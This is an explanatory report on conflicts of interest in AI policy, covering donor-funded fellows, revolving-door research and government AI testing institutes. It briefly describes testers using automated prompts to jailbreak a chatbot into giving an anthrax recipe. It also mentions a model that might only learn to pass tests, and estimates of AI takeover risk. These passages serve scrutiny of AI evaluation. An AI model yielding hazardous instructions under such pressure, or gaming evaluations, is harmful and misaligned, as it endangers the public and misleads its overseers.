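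### The documents about Ben Buchanan

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, in an article titled *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The headline is broader than the records support. They concern a hire that Matheny made before he joined RAND, and they don't bear on RAND's drafts of the 2023 order.

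While working in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Open Philanthropy had funded much of CSET, where Buchanan made his name, giving it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the government reimbursed it every month, so public money paid for his White House work.

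Buchanan, who later advised Anthropic, was one of the main designers of the limits on chip exports to China. The Examiner reports that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep such controls, and that Moskovitz was a major investor in the company's $124 million first funding round in early 2021. It treats this as a possible conflict of interest. Cruz went further in 2024, writing that large AI companies were using borrowed staff to advance an "anti-competitive agenda".

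The timing makes it unlikely that the chip controls were a favour to Anthropic. The administration announced the first big round in October 2022, when Anthropic was a small research company that hadn't yet released a product. Anthropic's letter supporting the controls came more than two years later. The controls hurt Chinese developers, which helps every American lab, and they cost Nvidia sales. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had spent his whole career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. If his views on China came before his tie to Anthropic, this is a case of selection. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, and says this gives the donors' preferences a larger place in the debate.

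### Fellows and trips that companies pay for

Two months after its article on Horizon, Politico reported on fellows partly funded by AI companies. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* relays the report. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal *Science*, had sent six AI specialists to Senate offices, including Schumer's. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's funds, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals supplied the rest.

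The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, and within weeks AAAS decided to send six fellows to Congress before the end of the year. Mundie said he had acted on his own and had not discussed the plan with any company he worked for, though he told "friends" who then chose to contribute. AAAS said the companies had no say in whom it hired or where the fellows worked. Stretton objected to this programme in nearly the same terms he had used against Horizon.

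Google and OpenAI were more directly linked to the AAAS fellows than Anthropic was to Horizon's. The two companies gave money to AAAS, which paid people who were advising senators on AI. Horizon's money came from a foundation whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. If indirect funding makes a Horizon fellow suspect, a direct corporate contribution should make an AAAS fellow more so. Nobody has identified a clause that a fellow in either program changed for a donor's benefit.

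*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office while Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in 2026 to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and others. Congress was preparing to take up AI legislation, and these companies wanted it to override the states' AI laws. A trip of a few days takes up less of an aide's time than a fellowship, but the companies were asking for something much more specific than Horizon's donors ever have.

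By Transformer's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. Horizon received a gift of $11.8 million in 2023, about twice the two labs' total, but that money paid for training and for fellows in agencies and think tanks as well as in Congress. Horizon also doesn't tell its fellows what to ask for, as Meta does with its lobbyists.

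### What a donation does to a nonprofit's advice

The best evidence on whether gifts alter policy advice comes from outside AI. For *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues collected the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to American federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016, and matched them with grants from the companies' charitable foundations. Shortly after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final version was closer to what the company had written.

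The last result is the most worrying. An official who reads similar arguments from a chemical company and a conservation charity may reasonably give them extra weight, because the two usually want different things. But if the company has just given the charity a grant, the official may be counting one opinion twice. Such grants are legal but hard to trace, so most officials wouldn't know about them.

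The timing makes it harder to explain the pattern as long-standing agreement between the company and the charity, but it doesn't rule out selection. A company may give to a charity because it has heard that the charity is about to take up a useful cause. The grant then helps the charity promote a position it would have taken anyway. Regulators would hear a distorted debate whether the grant changed the charity's position or only amplified it.

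The study applies more directly to a gift from Google to AAAS than to one from Open Philanthropy to RAND, since Google sells AI and makes its own requests of regulators. But its method would suit this whole dispute, because federal agencies have asked for public comments on AI several times since 2023, and both labs and think tanks have replied. A researcher could measure how closely each think tank's comments resembled Anthropic's and OpenAI's before and after it received money from someone with a stake in either company. If RAND's comments moved equally towards both labs', a shared interest in AI risk would explain the change better than loyalty to Anthropic.

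### Gifts from Anthropic's own wealth

For most of this history, the money came from people who had invested in Anthropic, but that is beginning to change. In 2025, Moskovitz transferred his stake in the company, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. His giving has supported groups including Horizon and RAND, so they could still benefit if Anthropic's shares rise, though he no longer would.

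The pledges by Anthropic and its founders could produce far larger sums. The company was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, before its stock-market listing, which made the 5% it has promised to charity worth $19 billion. A thousandth of that would be $19 million, well above what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023. But the pledges don't specify how much will go to groups that work on AI policy.

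In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and supports candidates who favour them. The gift was openly political, since Anthropic named itself as the donor and said what it wanted. A legislator would find it harder to account for the influence of a grant to a think tank that presents its work as independent.

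Rules against such conflicts vary in what they cover. Horizon does not accept corporate or government funding, according to fundsforNGOs, a website for charities seeking grants. That should rule out money from Anthropic, but not obviously money from an Anthropic founder or an engineer who became rich when the company listed. Think tanks can also have ties to Anthropic without receiving money from it. Matheny left Anthropic's trust because of RAND's policy work, but in October 2026 Richard Fontaine was serving as a trustee while running the Center for a New American Security, which also advises on AI policy.

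Public records may not reveal the new donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable among the grants Horizon received for 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let people set aside money for charity and recommend grants later. The filings name the fund's manager but not the person who recommended the grant. If an Anthropic employee paid for a Senate fellow through a Vanguard Charitable account, the senator could find only Vanguard Charitable's name in Horizon's tax records.

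## Whether officials favour companies that may hire them

Officials sometimes leave government for the companies they used to deal with. Critics fear that the hope of such a job makes officials lenient. It could also make them work harder, because companies want to hire people who are good at their jobs.

### Counting the moves

In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* listed 98 people who had held senior posts under President Biden and then joined the AI industry. The watchdog counted 22 hired by OpenAI, 14 by Anthropic and 9 by Meta.

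The researchers built the list by searching for former executive-branch staff who worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. They judged seniority from people's titles and the scope of their work, and checked career histories against professional biographies and government records. They defined the industry broadly, including chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI. Readers can therefore learn little about the labs from the total of 98, and the counts for single companies are more useful.

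Even these counts are hard to compare without knowing how many employees each company has, which the tracker doesn't list. OpenAI's count is about 1.6 times Anthropic's, so if OpenAI has more than 1.6 times as many employees, Anthropic has hired more Biden officials for its size. Meta, with nine former officials among tens of thousands of staff, has clearly hired fewer for its size than either lab.

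Total staff may be the wrong comparison, since former officials mostly don't write code. Anthropic had 70 people in its policy and global affairs team in September 2026, according to The Stack. The 14 would be a fifth of that team, although some of them may work in other departments. A fair comparison would need the same figure for OpenAI.

The tracker also covers only the Biden administration, so it can't show whether Trump's officials move to AI companies as often. Biden's political appointees all had to leave by January 2025, just as the labs were expanding, and the watchdog acknowledges that the new administration may have pushed out senior civil servants who had planned to stay. Many people with government experience were therefore looking for work at the same time.

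### Pleasing an employer or impressing one

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) describes two theories of how the hope of a company job affects officials. In the "rent-seeking" theory, companies hire former officials for their influence over old colleagues, so an ambitious official makes friends and is lenient with possible employers. In the "human capital" theory, companies hire them for their expertise, so an ambitious official learns the rules thoroughly and wins difficult cases. Under this theory, a lab that expected strict safety tests might want to hire the tester who found the most faults in its last model.

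The researchers tested these theories on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms, which may defend companies against the SEC. If these lawyers had been currying favour, their cases should have ended more gently than their colleagues' did. But when a case led to damages, they had won larger sums than their colleagues, and there was no evidence that they were less likely to involve criminal prosecutors or charge a chief executive.

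Lawyers who went to firms specialising in SEC cases were tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. These firms had the most use for an expert on the SEC, so the result fits the human capital theory.

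On some measures, however, SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts should matter most in these two cases.

The study also covers only what happens after the SEC files a case, so it would miss any investigation that a lawyer persuaded colleagues to drop. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, made a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found that current and former SEC employees were in contact long before cases reached court.

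Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, argue that the danger lies with senior officials. Several people review each piece of work by the SEC's ordinary staff, so one person has little room to favour a company. Senior officials decide which problems the agency pursues, and Cox and Thomas think a future employer could influence these choices more easily.

### Favours to particular employers

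Patent examiners have far more freedom than SEC lawyers. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers more than a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office, where supervisors approve most of a junior examiner's decisions without much scrutiny. Many examiners leave for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications for inventors.

Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally approve 60 of every 100 applications would approve 68 to 71 of every 100 from a future employer.

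Tabakovic and Wollmann found evidence that the extra leniency wasn't just a result of examiners going to work for firms whose good applications they had admired. The office distributes applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners couldn't choose the easy ones. The leniency was also strongest in years when firms were hiring. And patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a common measure of a patent's quality. Better applications should have led to more citations.

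Examiners even seem to have been lenient towards firms that never hired them. They granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, presumably because they wanted a job in that area and didn't yet know who would offer one. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a secret deal, a tacit understanding, or just a habit of being agreeable to firms that might hire them would all look the same in the data.

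The evidence on credit analysts, who work for private rating agencies and judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, supports both theories. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those from other agencies and found that analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before changing jobs. It found no evidence that the same analysts inflated ratings of other companies. The inflation was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

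In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, who issued 24,406 ratings between 2000 and 2009. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than their peers was 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank that underwrote the sort of deals Moody's rated. Analysts also became more accurate when their chances of being hired rose. Optimism didn't improve analysts' job prospects in general, but an analyst who was optimistic about one bank's deals was more likely to get a job at that bank.

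An analyst can therefore do good work on most deals and still rate one bank's deals generously. Kempf concludes that banning analysts from joining any bank would weaken their incentive to do good work, and that banning them only from joining banks whose deals they had recently rated would do less damage.

Favours seem most likely when one official can decide something for one company and nobody checks the decision closely. Many of the government decisions on AI that critics complain about don't fit this description. Export controls and reporting rules, for example, apply to every large lab, so they are a clumsy way to please one. But the officials who went on to work for labs were often senior enough to influence what the government worried about, which is where Cox and Thomas see the greatest risk. Officials who want to work on the most advanced AI also have only a handful of possible employers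 to please, whereas a patent examiner can hope for a job at any of dozens of law firms.

### What a company gets from a former official

A company might hire an official more for their contacts than for any favour they did it in office. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist knew as much as before but had lost a contact, and their revenue fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was bigger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on powerful committees. Revenue also fell when senators left unexpectedly, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

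This shows what clients will pay for contacts, not what the contacts achieve. Draca (2012), in *The revolving door*, acknowledges that the study has no direct evidence that clients got anything in return, though he thinks they must believe they do. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) compared interest groups' comments on proposed federal rules with the wording of the final rules. They found no evidence that revolving-door lobbyists helped groups get their wording adopted. Contacts may be more useful in Congress than in agencies, or some clients may be paying for contacts that don't help them.

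Anthropic hired several of Biden's staff in early 2025, after their colleagues had lost power. If contacts lose value when a politician leaves office, access to the sitting government can't have been the main reason. Anthropic may have wanted their expertise, or it may have been preparing for the next Democratic administration. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog, suspects the whole industry of such preparation, and it tracks former Biden staff because it thinks many of them will return to power.

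### The American officials who joined Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly ran the US AI Safety Institute for about a year and joined Anthropic soon after leaving in February 2025. Critics worry about her move because the institute tested Anthropic's models. But the institute's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were similar and came on the same day in August 2024, so they don't suggest that she preferred one company over the other.

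Tarun Chhabra worked on technology at the National Security Council, which advises the president, before moving to Anthropic. Two of his former colleagues there, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, also joined the company, according to the Revolving Door Project. OpenAI hired people with similar experience. Sasha Baker had worked at the council and the Defense Department, and Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz came from the Commerce Department office that subsidised chip factories. If Chhabra's old job made him a suspicious hire for Anthropic, the same would be true of these three at OpenAI.

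Ben Buchanan, who later advised Anthropic, has a good defence for the 2022 limits on chip exports to China, because the company was still small then. The defence is weaker for the rule the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, a week before Biden left office, which limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. By then Anthropic was a large company that might well hire departing officials, so any official who wanted to impress it had the most reason to do so at that time. Buchanan and Chhabra both held senior White House posts on technology when the rule came out, and Anthropic publicly supported it that April.

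The rule was still not much of a favour to Anthropic, because it limited how much computing power American cloud companies, including Anthropic's major backers Amazon and Google, could install abroad. It also continued a policy that the administration had followed for more than two years. The patent study found that officials were more lenient when they had a better chance of a job. To make a similar argument about the chip controls, a critic would need to show that part of the 2025 rule departed from the officials' earlier views and helped Anthropic more than OpenAI.

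People also move from AI research into government, as Paul Christiano did when he joined the American testing institute. Such officials might favour a former employer or former colleagues. deHaan and colleagues checked for this at the SEC and found that lawyers who had come from private firms got much the same results as other SEC lawyers, although the sample was small.

### What Britain required of Liam Booth-Smith and Rishi Sunak

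Britain has published far more than the United States about two of Anthropic's hires from government. In *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments reviewed an application from Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff in Downing Street, to take a full-time job in Anthropic's external affairs team. The committee asked whether the job could be a reward for something he had done in office, and whether he could give the company inside information or unfair influence.

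It thought there was limited risk that the job was a reward for what Booth-Smith had done in office. He had attended Sunak's 2023 Downing Street meeting with the heads of the labs, but said he had only observed. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, confirmed that he had taken no part in decisions specific to Anthropic. He got the job by answering an advertisement.

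The committee was more concerned about his influence, because Anthropic was trying to win business across the British government. For two years after leaving office, he couldn't lobby the government for Anthropic, advise it on government contracts or work on policies he had been specifically involved in. He also couldn't deal with the British government on the company's behalf unless officials contacted him first.

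Sunak's case was harder to judge because a prime minister is accountable for everything the government does. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments noted that he had introduced policies that could be seen as directly or indirectly benefiting a company like Anthropic. But the Cabinet Office said he had made no decision specific to Anthropic and had never met the company alone. Sunak said Anthropic first contacted him after he had stepped down as Leader of the Opposition. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

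The conditions on Rishi Sunak's part-time role at Anthropic limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and barred him from initiating contact with the government on the company's behalf until two years after he left office. Sunak described the role as similar to working in an internal think tank. He said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had founded.

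These findings are useful evidence, but they depend heavily on what the applicants, the company and the Cabinet Office told the committee. The committee's question about rewards was also narrow, because a prime minister could help a whole industry in the hope that some company in it would later hire him, without making a decision specific to any of them. The British institute that tests AI models, for example, might have appealed to several labs, so it is weak evidence of a favour to Anthropic. Sunak could just as easily have been thinking of OpenAI or of public safety. He has since taken a job at Microsoft too.

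The two-year conditions ran from when each man left government rather than when he started his new job. They had expired by the summer of 2026, less than a year after the committee approved Sunak's role. Parliament's rules still barred both men from paid lobbying, Sunak as an MP and Booth-Smith as a member of the House of Lords.

### Matt Clifford's two jobs

The next appointment, Matt Clifford's, caused much more trouble because he intended to keep a public job while working for Anthropic. Clifford had written the British government's plan for AI and advised the prime minister on it until 2025. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. At the start of September 2026, he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America.

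According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the government department responsible for ARIA had formally reviewed and approved the arrangement, and agreed that Clifford would withdraw from any business where a conflict might arise. This mattered because ARIA was paying for a commercial licence with Anthropic, as well as with other AI companies. Anthropic said its commercial discussions with ARIA took place behind an "ethical wall", a barrier that keeps information from someone with a conflict of interest, and that Clifford had played no part in them.

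Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, called Matt Clifford's chairing ARIA while working for Anthropic a "clear conflict of interest" and wrote to the government. Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA on 7 September, five days after taking the Anthropic job. He said he didn't want his new role to distract from the agency's work, but the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Jones (2026) reports in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that he agreed to stay until 6 November at the government's request, so he would hold both roles for two more months.

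Recusal is a sensible answer to an occasional conflict, but it works less well for someone whose job is to represent a supplier to governments and who also chairs a public agency that buys from it. Even if Clifford never discussed the licence, ARIA's staff knew where their chairman worked when they decided whether to renew it.

No evidence has emerged that Clifford did anything improper, and ARIA and Anthropic both say the safeguards against a conflict of interest worked. Onwurah asked to see the government's assessments of the conflict, which could show whether officials considered the pressure on ARIA's staff or only Clifford's own part in decisions.

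In February 2025 the British government signed a non-binding agreement with Anthropic to explore how Claude could improve public services. Booth-Smith and Sunak had already left office, but Clifford advised the prime minister until later that year, so an inquiry could reasonably ask whether he had any part in the agreement. The government signed a similar one with OpenAI in July, which makes special treatment for Anthropic less likely.

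### Whether anyone has shown a favour

Nobody has shown that any of these officials favoured Anthropic while in office because they hoped to work there. There is good evidence that the moves happened, and some of the officials had a chance to favour the company. Kelly's institute tested Anthropic's models, for instance, and Chhabra and Buchanan worked on technology policy that affected the company.

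Nobody has studied AI officials as Tabakovic and Wollmann studied patent examiners. The American officials who later joined OpenAI would make a good comparison group for those who joined Anthropic. If officials heading for Anthropic had sided with it in disputes between the two companies, and those heading for OpenAI had sided with OpenAI, shared concern about AI would not easily explain the pattern. The two lists contain only 36 people, and probably few of them ever had to choose between the companies, so researchers may learn more from individual emails and drafts than from statistics.

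### When former officials make enemies

Hiring people from one administration can also damage a company's relations with the next. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff had "aggravated" Trump officials working on AI, citing two people familiar with the situation. That June, Anthropic nearly gave its top government relations job to a Republican, but then called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

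Hiring former officials did not win Anthropic friendly treatment from this administration. The hires were only one source of friction. Another was the company's opposition to a ban on state AI laws. David Sacks later complained about Biden staff going to Anthropic, which shows that the resentment over the hires lasted.

The biggest conflict began with a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which restricted the military's use of Claude and stopped defence contractors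 from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had used two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, saying the Pentagon had enough grounds to see the continued use of Claude in its systems as a risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

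A disagreement about how the military could use Claude triggered this dispute. Dislike of Anthropic's staff may have made it harder to settle, but neither ruling is evidence that the hires caused the dispute. In his leaked memo, Amodei gave other reasons for the administration's hostility.

Another conflict led Anthropic to take its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, offline in June 2026. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the treasury secretary that he was worried about ways to "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The next day, according to Axios' *They screwed us*, the government imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic withdrew both models entirely. Jassy reported the problem even though Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors.

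Officials had threatened such controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without being threatened. One official also said Anthropic had known about the danger of the jailbreak and released Fable anyway, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release.

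Personal and political dislike appears to have made things worse. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences", and officials objected when it enlisted a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat". The account comes no closer than this to blaming Anthropic's political ties. It doesn't mention the former Biden staff, and the reported trigger was a warning about the models from one of Anthropic's investors.

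## Whether government testers can judge labs they depend on

Government institutes that test AI models recruit many of their specialists from AI companies, and they can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. A tester might therefore judge former colleagues leniently, or soften a report so that the lab will let the institute test its next model.

When the UK government set up its institute in 2023, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that companies' own safety research followed no common standard and that only governments could run tests requiring secret knowledge. For example, an AI company can't easily check whether its model's advice on a nerve agent would work if the people who know aren't allowed to tell the company. Government testers can ask those people, but they still need the company to give them access to its model.

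### How a pre-release test works

A test starts with an agreement that the company is free to refuse. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. According to its published approach, the British AI Safety Institute chooses models by estimating how dangerous they might be, based partly on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they will be.

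The lab then lets the testers use the model, but may tell them little about how it was made. The AI Security Institute says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". The Star reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train and build their best models. Both could be true if companies describe their methods in general terms and withhold the details. If a company had trained its model on questions resembling the institute's, testers who couldn't see the training data would struggle to tell a safe model from one that had only learned to pass the tests.

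Some tests measure what a model can do. In one, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours. Other tests measure how well a model's safeguards hold. A reporter watched four of the institute's specialists ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot.

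Testing is less straightforward when experts disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had defences in place when the institute began studying how to control models that might not behave as intended. The researchers had to simulate defences and then attack them. A tester's assumptions, including any picked up at a lab, affect a study like this more than they affect a count of how often a safeguard fails.

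The testers report problems to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back. This makes models safer, but it also means the testers are judging a product they helped improve. They may find it hard to criticize a fix they suggested.

The AI Security Institute keeps its methods confidential so that companies can't prepare for them. It has promised to publish only some of its results because, it says, many contain sensitive material. A company can also describe the institute's findings in its system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety tests that it publishes with the model. So the public may learn about a flaw only from the company whose model had it.

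The British institute can't make an unwilling lab cooperate or delay a release, though it could still test the model afterwards, as any customer could. The American centre, CAISI, is no stronger. Nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A US lab may have more to fear from officials who don't test its models but have harsher powers, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable in June 2026. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision.

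### Who works at the British institute

The institute's leaders in 2026 came from intelligence, government, universities and two of the large labs.

| Leader | Role | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director until August | GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency |
| Henry de Zoete | Director since August | Government adviser on AI, start-up founder |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Led OpenAI's governance team |
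| Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield | Chief scientist and research director | Led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, between them |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor |

The institute's page lists all of them except de Zoete, whose appointment appears in UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI.

None of these people is listed as a former Anthropic employee. If loyalty to old employers affected the institute's judgements, its leaders would probably favour OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are Anthropic's competitors. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and may have worked with some of the same people, so friendships could favour Anthropic. The list also covers only the leaders. The institute says its technical staff come from leading "industry, academic and nonprofit labs", but doesn't give numbers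 for each company.

Staff below the most senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. An engineer who could earn £2 million a year at a lab gives up about £3.7 million by working at the institute for two years. Someone willing to do that probably cares about the work. But some staff call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave, and the labs will probably still want to hire them.

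Former lab staff can also bring a company's assumptions with them. Irving recalls that when he left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he would have liked to do belonged inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks safety teams at companies pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. The theory of cultural capture predicts this sort of shared outlook, but Irving's weakened after he moved to government. His example is about research strategy, so it doesn't show how he or anyone else judged a particular model.

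Hogarth's conflict was financial. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked as though its value could soon reach $900 billion. At that price, a £10,000 stake from early 2023 would have grown to £2.25 million, before dilution from later share issues. Hogarth mentioned his mortgage and called the choice "expensive", but thought it was right.

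The sale removed an obvious conflict of interest. In April 2026 the institute's testers confirmed that Mythos was an unusually powerful hacking tool, which may well have made Anthropic look more valuable. If Hogarth, the institute's chair, had still held shares, he could have profited from his own staff's report. Neither the sale nor any rule could change whatever he had admired about the company when he invested.

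### The agreement with Anthropic in February 2025

The British government announced its agreement with Anthropic on 13 February 2025, the day it gave the institute its present name. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute would stop studying bias and no longer appeared to focus on the danger of AI escaping human control. Hogarth said the institute had concentrated on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed.

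The change of focus seems unlikely to have been a favour to Anthropic, though the timing looks awkward. Dropping bias spared every developer the same scrutiny, and Anthropic's leaders often talk about losing control of AI. In any case, the institute currently lists control, alignment and AI's influence on people's opinions among its research areas. Meyer's view that Britain was following the Trump administration, which had little patience for talk of AI safety, seems a better explanation.

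The agreement did create a more ordinary conflict of interest, because the government that tests Claude also hopes to use it. A minister who has announced a partnership also won't want tests to find the partner's model unsafe. The same is true of OpenAI, which signed a similar agreement five months later. There is no public evidence that a minister interfered with a test of either company's models.

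### Where the testers go next

Irving says he left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he is starting a nonprofit to research AI alignment. He remains an adviser to the institute. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for the nonprofit, so he now depends on a funder whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Beaumont returned to GCHQ. Of the senior Americans, Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic and Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

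These four people went to four different kinds of employer, so their moves don't show a pattern. They are also senior enough that people notice when they move. Testers who spend weeks trying to break a model could do more to shape a result, and hardly anyone would notice if one later joined the company that made it. A useful count would list every tester who left, where they went, and whether they had tested their new employer's models in the year before they moved.

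### Paul Christiano's government job and OpenAI seat

In April 2024 the Biden administration made Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute. His job was to design and run tests of advanced models, especially for dangers to national security, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He had ties to both main companies he would be testing. He had run a team at OpenAI and had once lived with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He had also belonged to Anthropic's oversight body until he joined the government, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

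The objections to his appointment concerned his beliefs more than these companies. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported in March 2024 that staff had threatened to resign. They feared his links with effective altruism, and with the view that the long-term future deserves priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also complained that officials had rushed the appointment. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, so "revolt" may be too strong.

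Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Biden's order had asked for work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". But Kaushik understood why scientists used to careful measurement might be uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks. This disagreement was about what to measure, and a tester can be wrong about that and still treat Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

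Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He also sits on its safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second restriction is sensible, because a director of OpenAI could otherwise help to test Anthropic's models, but it also removes him from the work the government hired him to do.

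Recusal can't address what happened before Christiano joined the board. Research on patent examiners found that they were most lenient when their future employers were hiring. To rule out something similar, an investigator would need to know when OpenAI first approached him and which companies' models he was testing at the time. No evidence suggests that he favoured OpenAI then.

The seat hasn't stopped him criticising the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that by November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said labs should stop some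 of their work on algorithms "right now". These harsh statements are about the whole industry, so they don't show what he would do with a damaging test result about OpenAI alone.

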